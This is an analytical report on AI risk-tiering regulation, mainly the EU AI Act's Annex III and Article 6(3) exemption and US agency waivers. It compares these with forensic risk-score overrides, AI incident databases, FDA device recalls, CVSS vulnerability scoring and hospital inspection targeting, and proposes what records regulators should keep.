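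The Commission sorted the incidents by the part of the Act that might cover them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 10% involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Roughly another 10% fell within the areas of Annex III. Many of these matched a listed use, such as CV screening, but a "considerable number" did not clearly match any, and many of those involved political disinformation.

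The review led to no change in Annex III. The Commission chose instead to monitor several uses, including companion and therapy chatbots, debt collection, tenant screening and political disinformation. It rejected a few other candidates, including cameras that detect traffic offences, which it judged less risky than the listed law enforcement uses mainly because the penalties are administrative rather than criminal.

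The review found that the prohibitions did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Article 7 gives the Commission no power over prohibited practices, so the European Union added the ban through legislation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Commission's caution is understandable because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and it had not finished its guidelines. Many member states thought it too early to amend the list, and the Commission expects better evidence once enforcement begins. However, early evidence has the advantage that the duties cannot yet have reduced the harm.

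The larger problem is that the Article 7 test compares risks that nobody has measured. The incident database does not record how many systems are in use, so it cannot show whether therapy chatbots cause more harm per system than CV-screening tools or are just more common. Because the benchmark is the risk of the listed uses, a new use could also meet the test without becoming more dangerous if those uses became safer.

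Weak evidence also makes it harder to add uses to the list or remove them. The Commission declined to add software for deciding on driving and firearms licences because there was "scant evidence" that it met the test, but it would also need evidence to remove a use that had turned out to be harmless. The next annual assessment, due in 2026, could at least include the number of incidents for each listed use and a rough estimate of how many systems are in service, so that later reviews could compare incident rates.

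## Records of overrides: when an assessor departs from the tier the rules give

Many forensic tools let the assessor override the result by replacing the risk level that the score gives with another one. AI schemes have similar provisions that let a provider in the EU or a US federal agency argue that a system on a high-risk list does not belong in the high tier. Researchers have counted forensic overrides and checked what happened afterwards, and their results suggest what to record when someone moves an AI system out of its tier.

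### Why allow overrides at all?

The people who write a rule can't foresee every relevant fact. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) mentions a woman whose past still counts towards a high score, though she is physically incapacitated and may no longer be able to commit the offences it predicts. Similarly, software that removes duplicate files from asylum applications works in one of the EU's listed areas but has no influence on who gets asylum. Without an override, an authority would have to impose pointless duties or rewrite the rule for each odd case.

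The objection to overrides is that unaided judgment predicts reoffending less well than a score does, and an override lets that judgment replace the score. The assessor may also count a fact twice, once in the score and again as a reason to depart from it. Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015) accepts that staff must sometimes base decisions on a person's individual qualities, but only where this is appropriate.

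Researchers can test both sides' claims. If assessors know something the rule leaves out, the adjusted levels should predict later offences better than the original ones.

### Who gets an override

Corrections staff in Quebec used the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, which adds up 43 items covering matters such as criminal history, work and drug use. The total places a person in one of five risk levels, from very low to very high, but staff could choose a different level. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined the first assessments of 15,744 people who were serving community sentences or less than two years in custody.

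Staff overrode the level for 650 people, or 4.1%. They raised it for 497 of them (76.5%) and lowered it for 153. Most overrides changed the level by one, but 62 people went up by two. The tool's guide may contribute to this pattern, because it limits downward moves to one level and sets no limit on upward ones.

Frechette and Lussier then used a decision tree, a statistical method that repeatedly splits a sample by whichever fact best separates the people with overrides from the rest. The score mattered most, with staff overriding the level for 12.6% of people at the two lowest levels and 2.3% of the others. Among the low scorers, the rate was 29.8% for those convicted of a violent or sexual crime and 54.1% for those who also seemed intimidating or controlling. All the overrides in this last group raised the level.

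When staff override more than half of a recognisable group, they are close to following an unwritten rule. Frechette and Lussier suggest that staff were managing risk more than correcting a prediction. The tool predicts reoffending of any kind, and a man with a steady job and one violent conviction may be unlikely to reoffend but could do great harm if he did. This concern is reasonable, but a scheme could address it openly by assessing severity separately. Frechette and Lussier also raise the possibility that staff give too much weight to frightening but rare events.

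Override rates vary widely between studies. Frechette and Lussier cite rates of 6.5% to 16.5% for adults and 7.0% to 58.7% for young people. Part of the variation comes from who is in the sample. The highest figure matches the rate in a Canadian study of 388 young people, about half of whom had committed sexual offences. Staff overrode the risk level for 74% of that half and 41.6% of the rest. An override rate for AI systems would similarly depend on the mix of products, so a high rate in one country would not by itself show that its providers were abusing the rules.

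Overrides also tend to cluster near cut-offs. When staff in Quebec lowered someone's level, that person's score was on average 3.4 points from the level below, compared with 4.9 points for people without an override. When staff raised someone's level, the score was also slightly closer than average to the level above, but this may only reflect the width of the levels. Staff mostly raised people from the two lowest levels, which span five and six points, so nobody in them is far from the next cut-off.

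Overrides may legitimately cluster just above a cut-off because another evaluator could easily have scored the same person below it, so a modest extra reason may be enough to justify the lower level. But an assessor who wants a particular level for other reasons will also find it easiest to defend when the score is close to the cut-off. Data on reoffending would help to tell these explanations apart. If the overrides were well founded, people whom staff moved down from a given score should reoffend less than those whom staff left in place at the same score.

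### Do overrides improve prediction?

An early study of the Ontario version of the tool found that overrides improved its predictions. Frechette and Lussier report that only 19 people in that study, 2.7% of the sample, had an override. If 9 of the 19 reoffended, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 68%, so the study is very weak evidence that overrides help.

They contrast it with a study of 38,689 people assessed with the same tool, which found an AUC of 0.740 for the score and 0.456 for the override. The 0.740 measures how well the score ranked people by risk, but the 0.456 is almost certainly not the AUC of the adjusted risk levels. Orton and colleagues found that Ontario staff left about 85% of levels unchanged. The adjusted levels would therefore still rank most pairs of people as the original levels did, and their AUC could hardly fall below 0.5.

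The AUC of 0.456 more likely measures how well the override itself predicts reoffending. If the predictor was only whether a person had an override, then overrides were about 9 percentage points less common among people who reoffended than among people who did not. This could happen even if every override were justified, because staff mostly raise the levels of people with low scores, who seldom reoffend. Someone whose score implies a 10% risk but whose true risk is 20% deserves a higher level, yet may still be less likely to reoffend than the average person in the sample.

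Orton and colleagues compared the original and adjusted risk levels for the same 40,539 people in Ontario, probably including most of those in the other study. Staff overrode 15.4% of the original levels, raising the level in 94.1% of those cases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, made the same comparison for 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers scored each person on 15 items, and the score placed the person in one of four levels. Under federal policy, overrides were supposed to be rare, and a supervisor had to approve each one. Officers could change the level as a matter of policy for four groups: people convicted of sex offences, people with persistently violent behaviour, people with severe mental illness, and young people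 with extensive criminal histories. To change anyone else's level, officers had to write a justification.

Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of those overrides raised it. The table covers only the people with overrides. The AUCs measure how well each set of levels predicted an arrest within two years.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels | Share placed in the highest level |
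|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 93% |
| Policy: other groups | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 31% |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 62% |

Predictive accuracy fell most under the policy on sex offences, which required the least judgment from officers. They put almost everyone it covered in the highest level, so the level barely predicted who would be arrested. Discretionary overrides reduced accuracy less. An exception for a whole category can therefore be worse than case-by-case judgment if the category is only weakly related to the outcome.

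How an override affects predictive accuracy depends on which outcome matters. Cohen and colleagues counted arrests for any felony or misdemeanour, while an officer who overrides a sex offender's level is presumably worried about another sex offence. *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), the thesis behind the Ontario article, found that adjusted levels predicted sexual reoffending slightly better than the original ones in some cases. The difference was not statistically significant for people convicted of violent or sexual offences, but the result still shows why an assessor should record which harm an override is meant to prevent.

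The officers' written reasons also suggest double counting. Officers cited substance abuse, the most common reason, in 25.1% of the discretionary overrides with recorded reasons and criminal history in 9.6%, although the tool already scores both.

Of the people whom officers moved to the highest level by override, 16.9% were arrested within two years. Cohen and colleagues' regression implies a rate of about 39% for matched people whose scores had put them in that level. Anyone who read "high risk" in a file without knowing about the override would greatly overestimate the chance of an arrest.

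### The trouble with judging an upward override

People at higher risk levels get closer supervision, which might prevent some offences. Frechette and Lussier warn that if it does, a correct override to a higher level will look like a mistake, because the person does not reoffend.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This does not rule the explanation out, because both figures count the same arrests of the same people. Sorting those people differently could not change the overall rate, however well supervision worked.

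An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, is more informative. It found that people with overrides reoffended at similar rates to others with the same original level. But we can't tell from the arrest records whether the officers failed to pick out people who were more dangerous than their scores implied, or picked the right people and then prevented some of their offences through extra supervision.

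Downward overrides avoid much of this problem because they reduce the supervision that can hold reoffending down. They are also closer to what AI providers do. Cohen and colleagues describe one study in which most overrides were downward, a 2018 analysis by Guay and Parent of 3,646 people in Canada. Staff lowered the level for 144 people and raised it for 93, and the adjusted levels again predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Cohen and colleagues' summary doesn't separate the results by direction, so it can't show whether the downward overrides made the predictions worse.

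### The EU exemption

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider keep a system out of the high tier even though its purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk through product law. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the draft or closely follow it.

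| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
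| It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The third gives the software the most influence, since it lets an official reconsider a completed decision after the software flags it as unusual, as long as the official properly reviews the case. The other three confine the software to tasks that barely affect the decision. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, gives the example of software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own inputs, which would count as a narrow procedural task.

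According to the draft, a provider that meets a condition does not also have to show that the system poses no significant risk. This should help reliability, since two assessors could easily disagree about how likely harm is. But the European Commission adds that providers must read the conditions in light of the requirement that the system not "materially influence" the outcome, so assessors still have to judge how much influence it has. For example, a search tool that finds legal provisions for a benefits official looks preparatory, but if it always listed the provisions favouring refusal first, it might influence the official almost as much as a recommendation would.

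No system that profiles people can use the exemption, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The European Commission describes software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. It could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

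The exemption would probably not settle the dispute over the rota tool. The tool may not profile anyone, but it proposes a specific rota, which is more than a preparatory or procedural task. It is high-risk if its purpose matches the clause on the terms of work, and the two assessors would still have to agree on whether it does.

### Who checks the provider

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. Before putting the system on the market, it must record the system's intended purpose, why it matches a use in Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. It must give this assessment to a market surveillance authority on request. According to the draft, it must also register the system in an EU database, where companies considering buying it can see that the provider has claimed the exemption.

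Nobody has to approve a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Under Article 80, an authority can evaluate the system later, require the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules and order other corrective action. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Oversight therefore depends heavily on how many claims the authorities examine. If a fifth of claims were wrong, an authority that reviewed 100 at random could estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points. If it waited for complaints, it would learn little about the claims that attracted none.

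Providers can also stay out of the high tier by concluding that their system does not match any use listed in Annex III. They then have no duty to document or register, as they would if they accepted a match and claimed an exemption. The maker of the rota tool would therefore have good reason to argue that the tool falls outside the clause on the terms of work, even if an exemption were available. The database could show very few exemptions even if many doubtful systems stayed out of the high tier this way.

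Forensic assessors can hide a departure in the same way. A probation officer who wants a different level could change the score on an ambiguous item, and near a cut-off a single point is enough to change the level. A Canadian official could revise one answer in the questionnaire. In each case the file would show no override.

### Determinations and waivers in US agencies

US federal agencies can reduce the duties on a system in two ways under memorandum M-25-21. An agency can remove a use from the high-impact tier by determining that, although it is on the presumed high-impact list, it does not meet the definition of high-impact, for instance because staff do not rely on the output as a principal basis for decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one or more required practices for a particular system, but must find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk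 to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

A waiver leaves a system in the high-impact tier but removes some of the tier's intended protections. An inventory could list two systems as "high-impact" even though the agency tested only one before deployment and waived testing for the other. Anyone comparing the harm the two systems later caused would need to know about the waiver.

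Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. To calculate an override rate from them, a researcher would need to separate uses that an agency never presumed to be high-impact from those it presumed to be high-impact and then released from that presumption. The rate is the number released divided by the number presumed to be high-impact. Dividing by all of the agency's AI uses would make the rate look much smaller, because most uses are probably never presumed to be high-impact.

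### Opposite directions, opposite incentives

When probation officers override a risk level, they mostly raise it, while AI exemptions can only lower the tier. The likely reason is that officers and AI providers have more to lose from opposite mistakes. An officer who leaves a dangerous person at a low level may be blamed for a new crime, whereas needless supervision mostly burdens the person under it. An AI provider has to pay for needless duties, while a tier that is too low mostly harms the people its system affects.

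For AI exemptions, as for forensic overrides, a plausible reason and a signed approval are poor evidence that an override improves the classification. The forensic results do not show that AI exemptions will be wrong, because the two settings differ. Officers made poor predictions partly because they reacted to frightening offences, a problem providers do not have. Officers could also use any reason that a supervisor would accept, while providers must fit their reasons into four fixed conditions.

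Suppose again that 1,555 AI systems match the criteria for a high tier and that 70 of them, or 4.5%, would cause serious harm in a year if no duties applied. Providers claim exemptions for a fifth of the systems, or 311. If the exemptions are unrelated to how dangerous a system is, about 14 of the 311 will cause serious harm. If the exempt systems are as safe as those outside the tier, where the rate is 0.36%, only about one will. If providers mostly use exemptions to get dangerous systems past the rules, more than 14 will.

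One year of good records could distinguish these cases. The comparison is also cleaner than for an upward override, because neither the exempt systems nor those outside the tier have high-risk duties that could hide their harm. The two groups would still need similar incident reporting.

### What to record

The federal probation data come close to a model for recording overrides. For each person, Cohen and colleagues had the original risk level, the adjusted level, the type of override and any later arrest, along with the officer's reasons for most discretionary overrides. They also had data on people without overrides, so they could compare the two groups.

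The assessment that an EU provider must write already covers part of what an override record needs. It gives the tier that the system would otherwise have had and the reason for leaving it, and the move is always to a lower tier. It lacks the outcome, because a successful claim of exemption usually also frees the provider from the duty to report serious incidents. Authorities could ask providers of exempt systems to report these incidents anyway, which would be a far smaller burden than the full set of high-risk duties.

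A usable record would hold the following for each system:

- the original tier and the provision that led to it
- the new tier, or the particular duties that someone waived
- the reason, chosen from a fixed list and explained in a few sentences
- the harm that the assessor considered and judged unlikely
- who made the decision, who approved it, and whether either would have borne the duties
- the number of systems or users in service each year
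- serious incidents, complaints and any later reclassification

A fixed list of reasons lets researchers count overrides by reason, which is hard to do with free text. The explanation matters too, because a provider can tick "preparatory task" without thinking about it. The number of systems in service lets researchers calculate rates of harm.

The record should also include a sample of systems whose providers decided that no listed use applied, since those decisions are otherwise unrecorded. An authority could ask randomly selected providers in the eight Annex III areas to explain why their products fall outside the list. If many explanations resembled exemption claims, the number of registered exemptions would be a poor guide to how often providers depart from the high tier.

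Overrides can also show where a rule needs changing. In Quebec, staff overrode more than half of the levels in a group identified by three facts, and the tool's developers could test whether those facts should be added to the tool. The AI Act allows the European Commission to add, change or delete exemption conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence. If most exemption claims for one kind of use relied on the same condition and the exempted systems caused almost no harm, the Commission could consider removing that use from Annex III. If those systems caused as much harm as the ones that stayed in the high tier, it would have grounds to delete the condition.

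## Incident and recall records: do higher tiers see more harm?

One way to test a tiering scheme is to look at past harms and identify the tier of each system involved. Public databases now list thousands of harms involving AI, but few researchers have sorted them by legal tier, and nobody knows how many systems each tier contains. Older tiering schemes for medical devices, software flaws and hospitals have better records, and researchers have checked how well those schemes predicted problems.

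### AI incidents sorted by tier

The European Commission made a rough attempt to compare incidents across risk tiers in its first annual review of Annex III. Its figures imply that about 80% or more of the 3,791 incidents fell outside the high tier.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) automated a much larger mapping in *RiskNet*. They drew on two public incident databases and hundreds of millions of news items, mostly in English and Chinese. They used language models to find reports of specific harms, then grouped 264,776 of these reports into 54,386 incidents. Another model assigned each incident to one of the four levels of the EU's risk pyramid.

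The risk levels are the weakest part of the dataset. To train and test the model, Zhang and colleagues had two experts label 2,285 incidents, with a third to settle disagreements. The two experts' kappa was 0.74, but they were revising labels that another model had proposed, which probably raised their agreement. On the test incidents, the final model matched the experts' risk level only 54% of the time, compared with 94% for whether the harm came before or after the system's release.

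Errors on this scale would hide large differences between tiers. Suppose the model is right 54% of the time whatever the true tier, and its mistakes fall evenly across the other three. If 10% of incidents really belonged in the high tier, the model would put about 19% there. If 50% did, it would put about 35% there.

A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, but news stories also tend to omit this and describe what somebody did with the system. The most common kinds of harm in the dataset include cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%) and fraud and scams (12%). Many of these cases probably involve criminals misusing general tools, and under the Commission's draft guidelines the intended purpose does not include misuse. Such incidents fall outside the high tier, but they don't show that legislators overlooked a dangerous use. Criminal law may be a better remedy for fraud than duties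 on the maker of a voice generator.

### What incident counts leave out

The main databases define an incident differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if the AI system led to harm. It classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards and lists them separately. A self-driving car that narrowly missed a cyclist would be an incident in the first database and at most a hazard in the second.

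Counting incidents is also hard when one event produces dozens of articles. In a test with known answers, the method that Zhang and colleagues used produced 476 incidents when there were only 351. If it split events at the same rate everywhere, the true count would be about 40,000 rather than 54,386. Counting only serious incidents also requires deciding what is serious. Coders may disagree about a two-hour wrongful arrest, for example, if one of them counts only physical injury as serious.

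Most of the records depend on what journalists notice. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the key limitations of research that uses such records. If journalists covered one in 10 harms from high-risk systems but only one in 50 from other systems, the high tier would look five times as harmful even if harm was equally common in both. Language models have made it easy to sort the reports in new ways, as Mylius (2025) did for the AI Incident Database in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, but sorting can't recover harms that nobody reported.

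The biggest gap is the denominator, the number of systems in use in each tier. In an invented example, a database holds 1,000 incidents, 200 of which involve high-risk systems, close to the split in the Commission's review. The market in this example has 100,000 AI systems, but nobody knows how many are high-risk.

| | High tier | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 800 |
| Systems, if 5% are high-risk | 5,000 | 95,000 |
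| Incidents per 1,000 systems | 40 | 8.4 |
| Systems, if 30% are high-risk | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 systems | 6.7 | 11.4 |

Eighty percent of incidents fall outside the high tier, but how common harm is in each tier depends on the share of systems that are high-risk. If 5% are, harm is almost five times as common in the high tier as outside it. If 30% are, harm is less common in the high tier, and the scheme appears to rank risk in the wrong order. Published estimates of the high-risk share cover both figures, so the incident figure is compatible with either a very good scheme or a useless one.

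Knowing the number of systems would not be enough either, because one chatbot may hold a billion conversations while a hospital's triage tool is used on a few thousand patients. If high-risk systems were 5% of all systems but accounted for 40% of all uses, the high tier would be almost five times as harmful as the lower tiers per system, but less than half as harmful per use. The rate per system is more useful for judging whether the duties are worth their cost, since a provider pays for them once per product. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system would care more about the rate per use.

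### What Article 73 will add

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure has been disrupted.

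The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so reports will start when the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Early reports will come mainly from newer systems, because most systems already on sale will be exempt at first.

These reports will not depend on press interest, and the law defines how serious an incident must be to be reported. Providers must also register Annex III systems in an EU database, which will count the systems but not the people they affect. With both records, the Commission could check whether hiring tools cause more serious incidents per system than credit-scoring tools, which would help it decide which uses to keep on the list.

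But reports under Article 73 won't give researchers a fair comparison between tiers, because they would be comparing mandatory reports on high-risk systems with newspaper stories about the rest. Some harms from high-risk systems will also go unreported, since providers can only report what they know about.

### Medical devices and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three risk classes. Tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and pacemakers in class III. The maker of a class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Most class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

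*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers all 28,556 devices that came to market by these two routes from 2008 to 2017, and their recalls up to the end of 2019. The FDA grades recalls too, and its most serious grade is for faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
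| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall of the most serious grade | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After adjusting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that the rate of first recalls was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, it was 7.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1). So the stricter route did contain the riskier devices, even though they had passed clinical trials that should have removed some of the danger.

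Earlier researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion, largely because they divided by the number of recalls rather than the number of devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues in which 80 of 113 high-risk recalls (71%) were for 510(k) devices. But 99% of the devices Dubin and colleagues counted had entered by the 510(k) route, so a 71% share of recalls doesn't show that these devices are recalled more often than others.

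Another study did use a denominator, but probably the wrong one. According to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, Day and colleagues examined the 20 companies responsible for most recalls. They found 1,461 recalls for 8,202 devices with 510(k) clearance (17.8%) and 121 recalls for 7,789 with premarket approval (1.6%), and concluded that 510(k) devices were recalled 11.5 times as often. Dubin and colleagues suspect that the 7,789 included supplements, which are approvals for changes to an existing device. The FDA records a recall under the original device even when a supplement caused it, so counting supplements as devices would make the recall rate for premarket approval far too low. If fewer than about 680 of the 7,789 were original devices, that rate would be higher than the 510(k) rate. There would have to be about 10 supplements per device on average, and earlier studies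 reported medians between 6.5 and 50.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. The maker of Essure, a sterilisation implant, withdrew it without a formal recall. A metal hip implant that did widespread damage received only a middle-grade recall, while a surgical stapler that did much less received the most serious grade. The FDA and manufacturers also monitor devices with premarket approval more closely. This could explain part of the difference in overall recalls, but it could explain all of the difference in the most serious recalls only if it made the faults behind them about seven times as likely to be detected. That seems unlikely for faults that can kill.

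The approval route also only approximates the risk class. In the study by Zuckerman and colleagues, 13 of the 80 devices with 510(k) clearance were in class III.

Even when a tiering scheme ranks devices correctly, most of the harm can occur outside the highest tier. Only 16 of the 232 devices with a recall of the most serious grade had premarket approval, so an authority that monitored only devices with this approval would have missed 93% of the 232. Such recalls affected 5.2% of devices with premarket approval and 0.8% of the others, but the others were far more numerous.

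### AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled medical devices come closest to being a set of AI systems with both official tiers and official records of failure, but nearly all of them entered the US market through the 510(k) route, so there is little to compare across tiers. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 (4.8%). Neither study compared risk classes, and Ren and colleagues name risk class as a subject for later research.

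One of the study's variables is close to a risk tier. The FDA lets accredited outside reviewers assess some devices but excludes those with a high-risk profile. In a model that adjusted for other features, the excluded devices had a recall rate 1.67 times that of eligible devices, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.86 to 5.05. Without adjustment, excluded devices were recalled less often (4.1%, compared with 5.5% of eligible devices). These results give no evidence either way on whether higher-tier devices are recalled more often.

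Other device characteristics were more informative about recalls. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. They affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high if the manufacturer was publicly traded.

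The EU's Annex III classifies systems by purpose, so it uses none of these facts. An authority could still use them to decide which high-risk products to inspect first. It would need to be careful with company type, because the study does not adjust for how many people used each device, and a large company may have more customers to notice faults.

### Software flaws and later attacks

Security teams learn of more than 4,000 new software flaws a month and can't deal with them all at once. Many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". Canada's questionnaire for AI projects works in much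 the same way, but only CVSS has a long record that researchers can check.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's score as it stood 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency listed as exploited in the next 180 days had been in the top 5%. They did the same with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the coming 30 days. The last column gives the number that a random 5% would include on average.

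| Flaws published | Number | Later listed as exploited | In top 5% by CVSS | In top 5% by EPSS | In a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2.0 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

Severity scores did better than chance in both periods but missed most of the flaws that attackers later used. EPSS was clearly better in 2025. The 2026 result is too close to call because breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five.

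Ties matter because so many flaws share a score. In 2025 only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, so Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill the other 1,678 places by publication date from a larger group that scored exactly 9.8. An authority with one high tier for AI has a more extreme version of this problem, because every system in the tier is tied and the tier doesn't help it choose which to inspect first.

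CVSS seems much better when judged only by the scores of exploited flaws, but this evidence is hard to interpret without the scores of the other flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 of which attackers were known to have used. Twelve of the 13 scored above 7. If 70% of the other 587 also scored above 7, we would expect about nine of the 13 to do so by chance.

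Part of the trouble may be that assessors answer the eight questions differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 regular users to score four flaws each. One question, "scope", is whether an attack on one component can affect resources beyond it. For each of the five flaws used to test this question, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other. Agreement was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 1 (perfect agreement).

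Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat assessments, 51 (43%) changed level. Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions because they were known to cause disagreement, so agreement is probably better in ordinary use. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used mostly randomly selected flaws, found that 38% of assessments gave a different severity level from the official US database.

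Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate. About 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, which amounts to a hidden override.

Disagreements like these can change which flaws get attention. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published in December 2025 that one organisation scored at 9.9. The official database later listed it at 8.8, which moved it from "critical" to "high" and out of the top 5%. It was added to the list of exploited flaws in March 2026.

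A new version of the scoring rules can also move flaws between levels. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared two versions on the same 113 flaws, and the average score rose from 6.37 to 7.55. Someone who saw only the yearly averages might think software had become more dangerous. The same could happen to AI records when legislators redefine a term such as "safety component".

The organisation that maintains CVSS says the score measures severity and warns against using it to measure risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is. This is a fair defence of the score but a weaker defence of its users, since 59% of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed used it to decide what to fix first. CVSS and EPSS may work best together. In 2025, the flaws in the top 5% by either score made up about 9% of all flaws and included 19 of the 40 that were exploited.

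### Can a tier guide scrutiny without predicting harm?

Defenders of a tiering scheme can argue more generally that a tier might help an authority decide where to look, even if it ranks harm badly. England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, built a tool for this purpose, so its record is a good test of the argument. According to *Wisdom of patients*, the law required the regulator to target its inspections by risk, and its budget was due to fall by 13% by 2019.

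The tool combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. It scored each indicator 0, 1 or 2, then placed each hospital trust in one of six bands based on its total as a percentage of the worst possible score. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the bands with the results of 103 later inspections, in which large teams of specialists rated each trust outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate.

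In the three riskier bands, 39 of the 50 trusts (78%) received one of the two poor ratings, compared with 43 of the 53 trusts (81%) in the safer bands. This difference could be due to chance. The true rate of poor ratings in the riskier bands could plausibly be anywhere from 19 percentage points lower to 12 points higher than in the safer bands.

The argument about scrutiny fails on these figures. If the regulator could carry out only 50 inspections, it would find 39 poorly performing trusts by choosing from the riskier bands and about 40 by choosing at random. Even a perfect tool would find only about 10 more than random selection, because four-fifths of all trusts were performing poorly.

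The tool did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in band 1, the riskiest band, 6 were inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76. A random 27 would be expected to include three or four inadequate trusts. An inspector with time for only 27 visits might reasonably have started with band 1, but would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts, and the difference between the bands could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

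The inspectors' ratings may be partly to blame. *Accounting for failure* reports doubts about the objectivity of such judgments, and describes hospitals that gave inspectors a special welcome. Griffiths and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have been too simple, since it gave every indicator equal weight, or that figures for a whole trust may have hidden poor care in one part of it. None of these explanations makes the tool a good way to choose whom to inspect, because if the purpose of an inspection is to find poor care, the tiers have to predict where inspectors will find it.

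The defence is stronger where scrutiny has another purpose. An authority might inspect power-grid software because a failure would be catastrophic, even if it expects to find fewer faults there than in scheduling tools. A regulator can also require every provider in a tier to keep records, which makes later inspections easier whether or not those providers are the most dangerous. The hospital study tested neither benefit. A regulator who relies on these benefits, rather than on the claim that higher tiers contain more harm, should say so and measure them.

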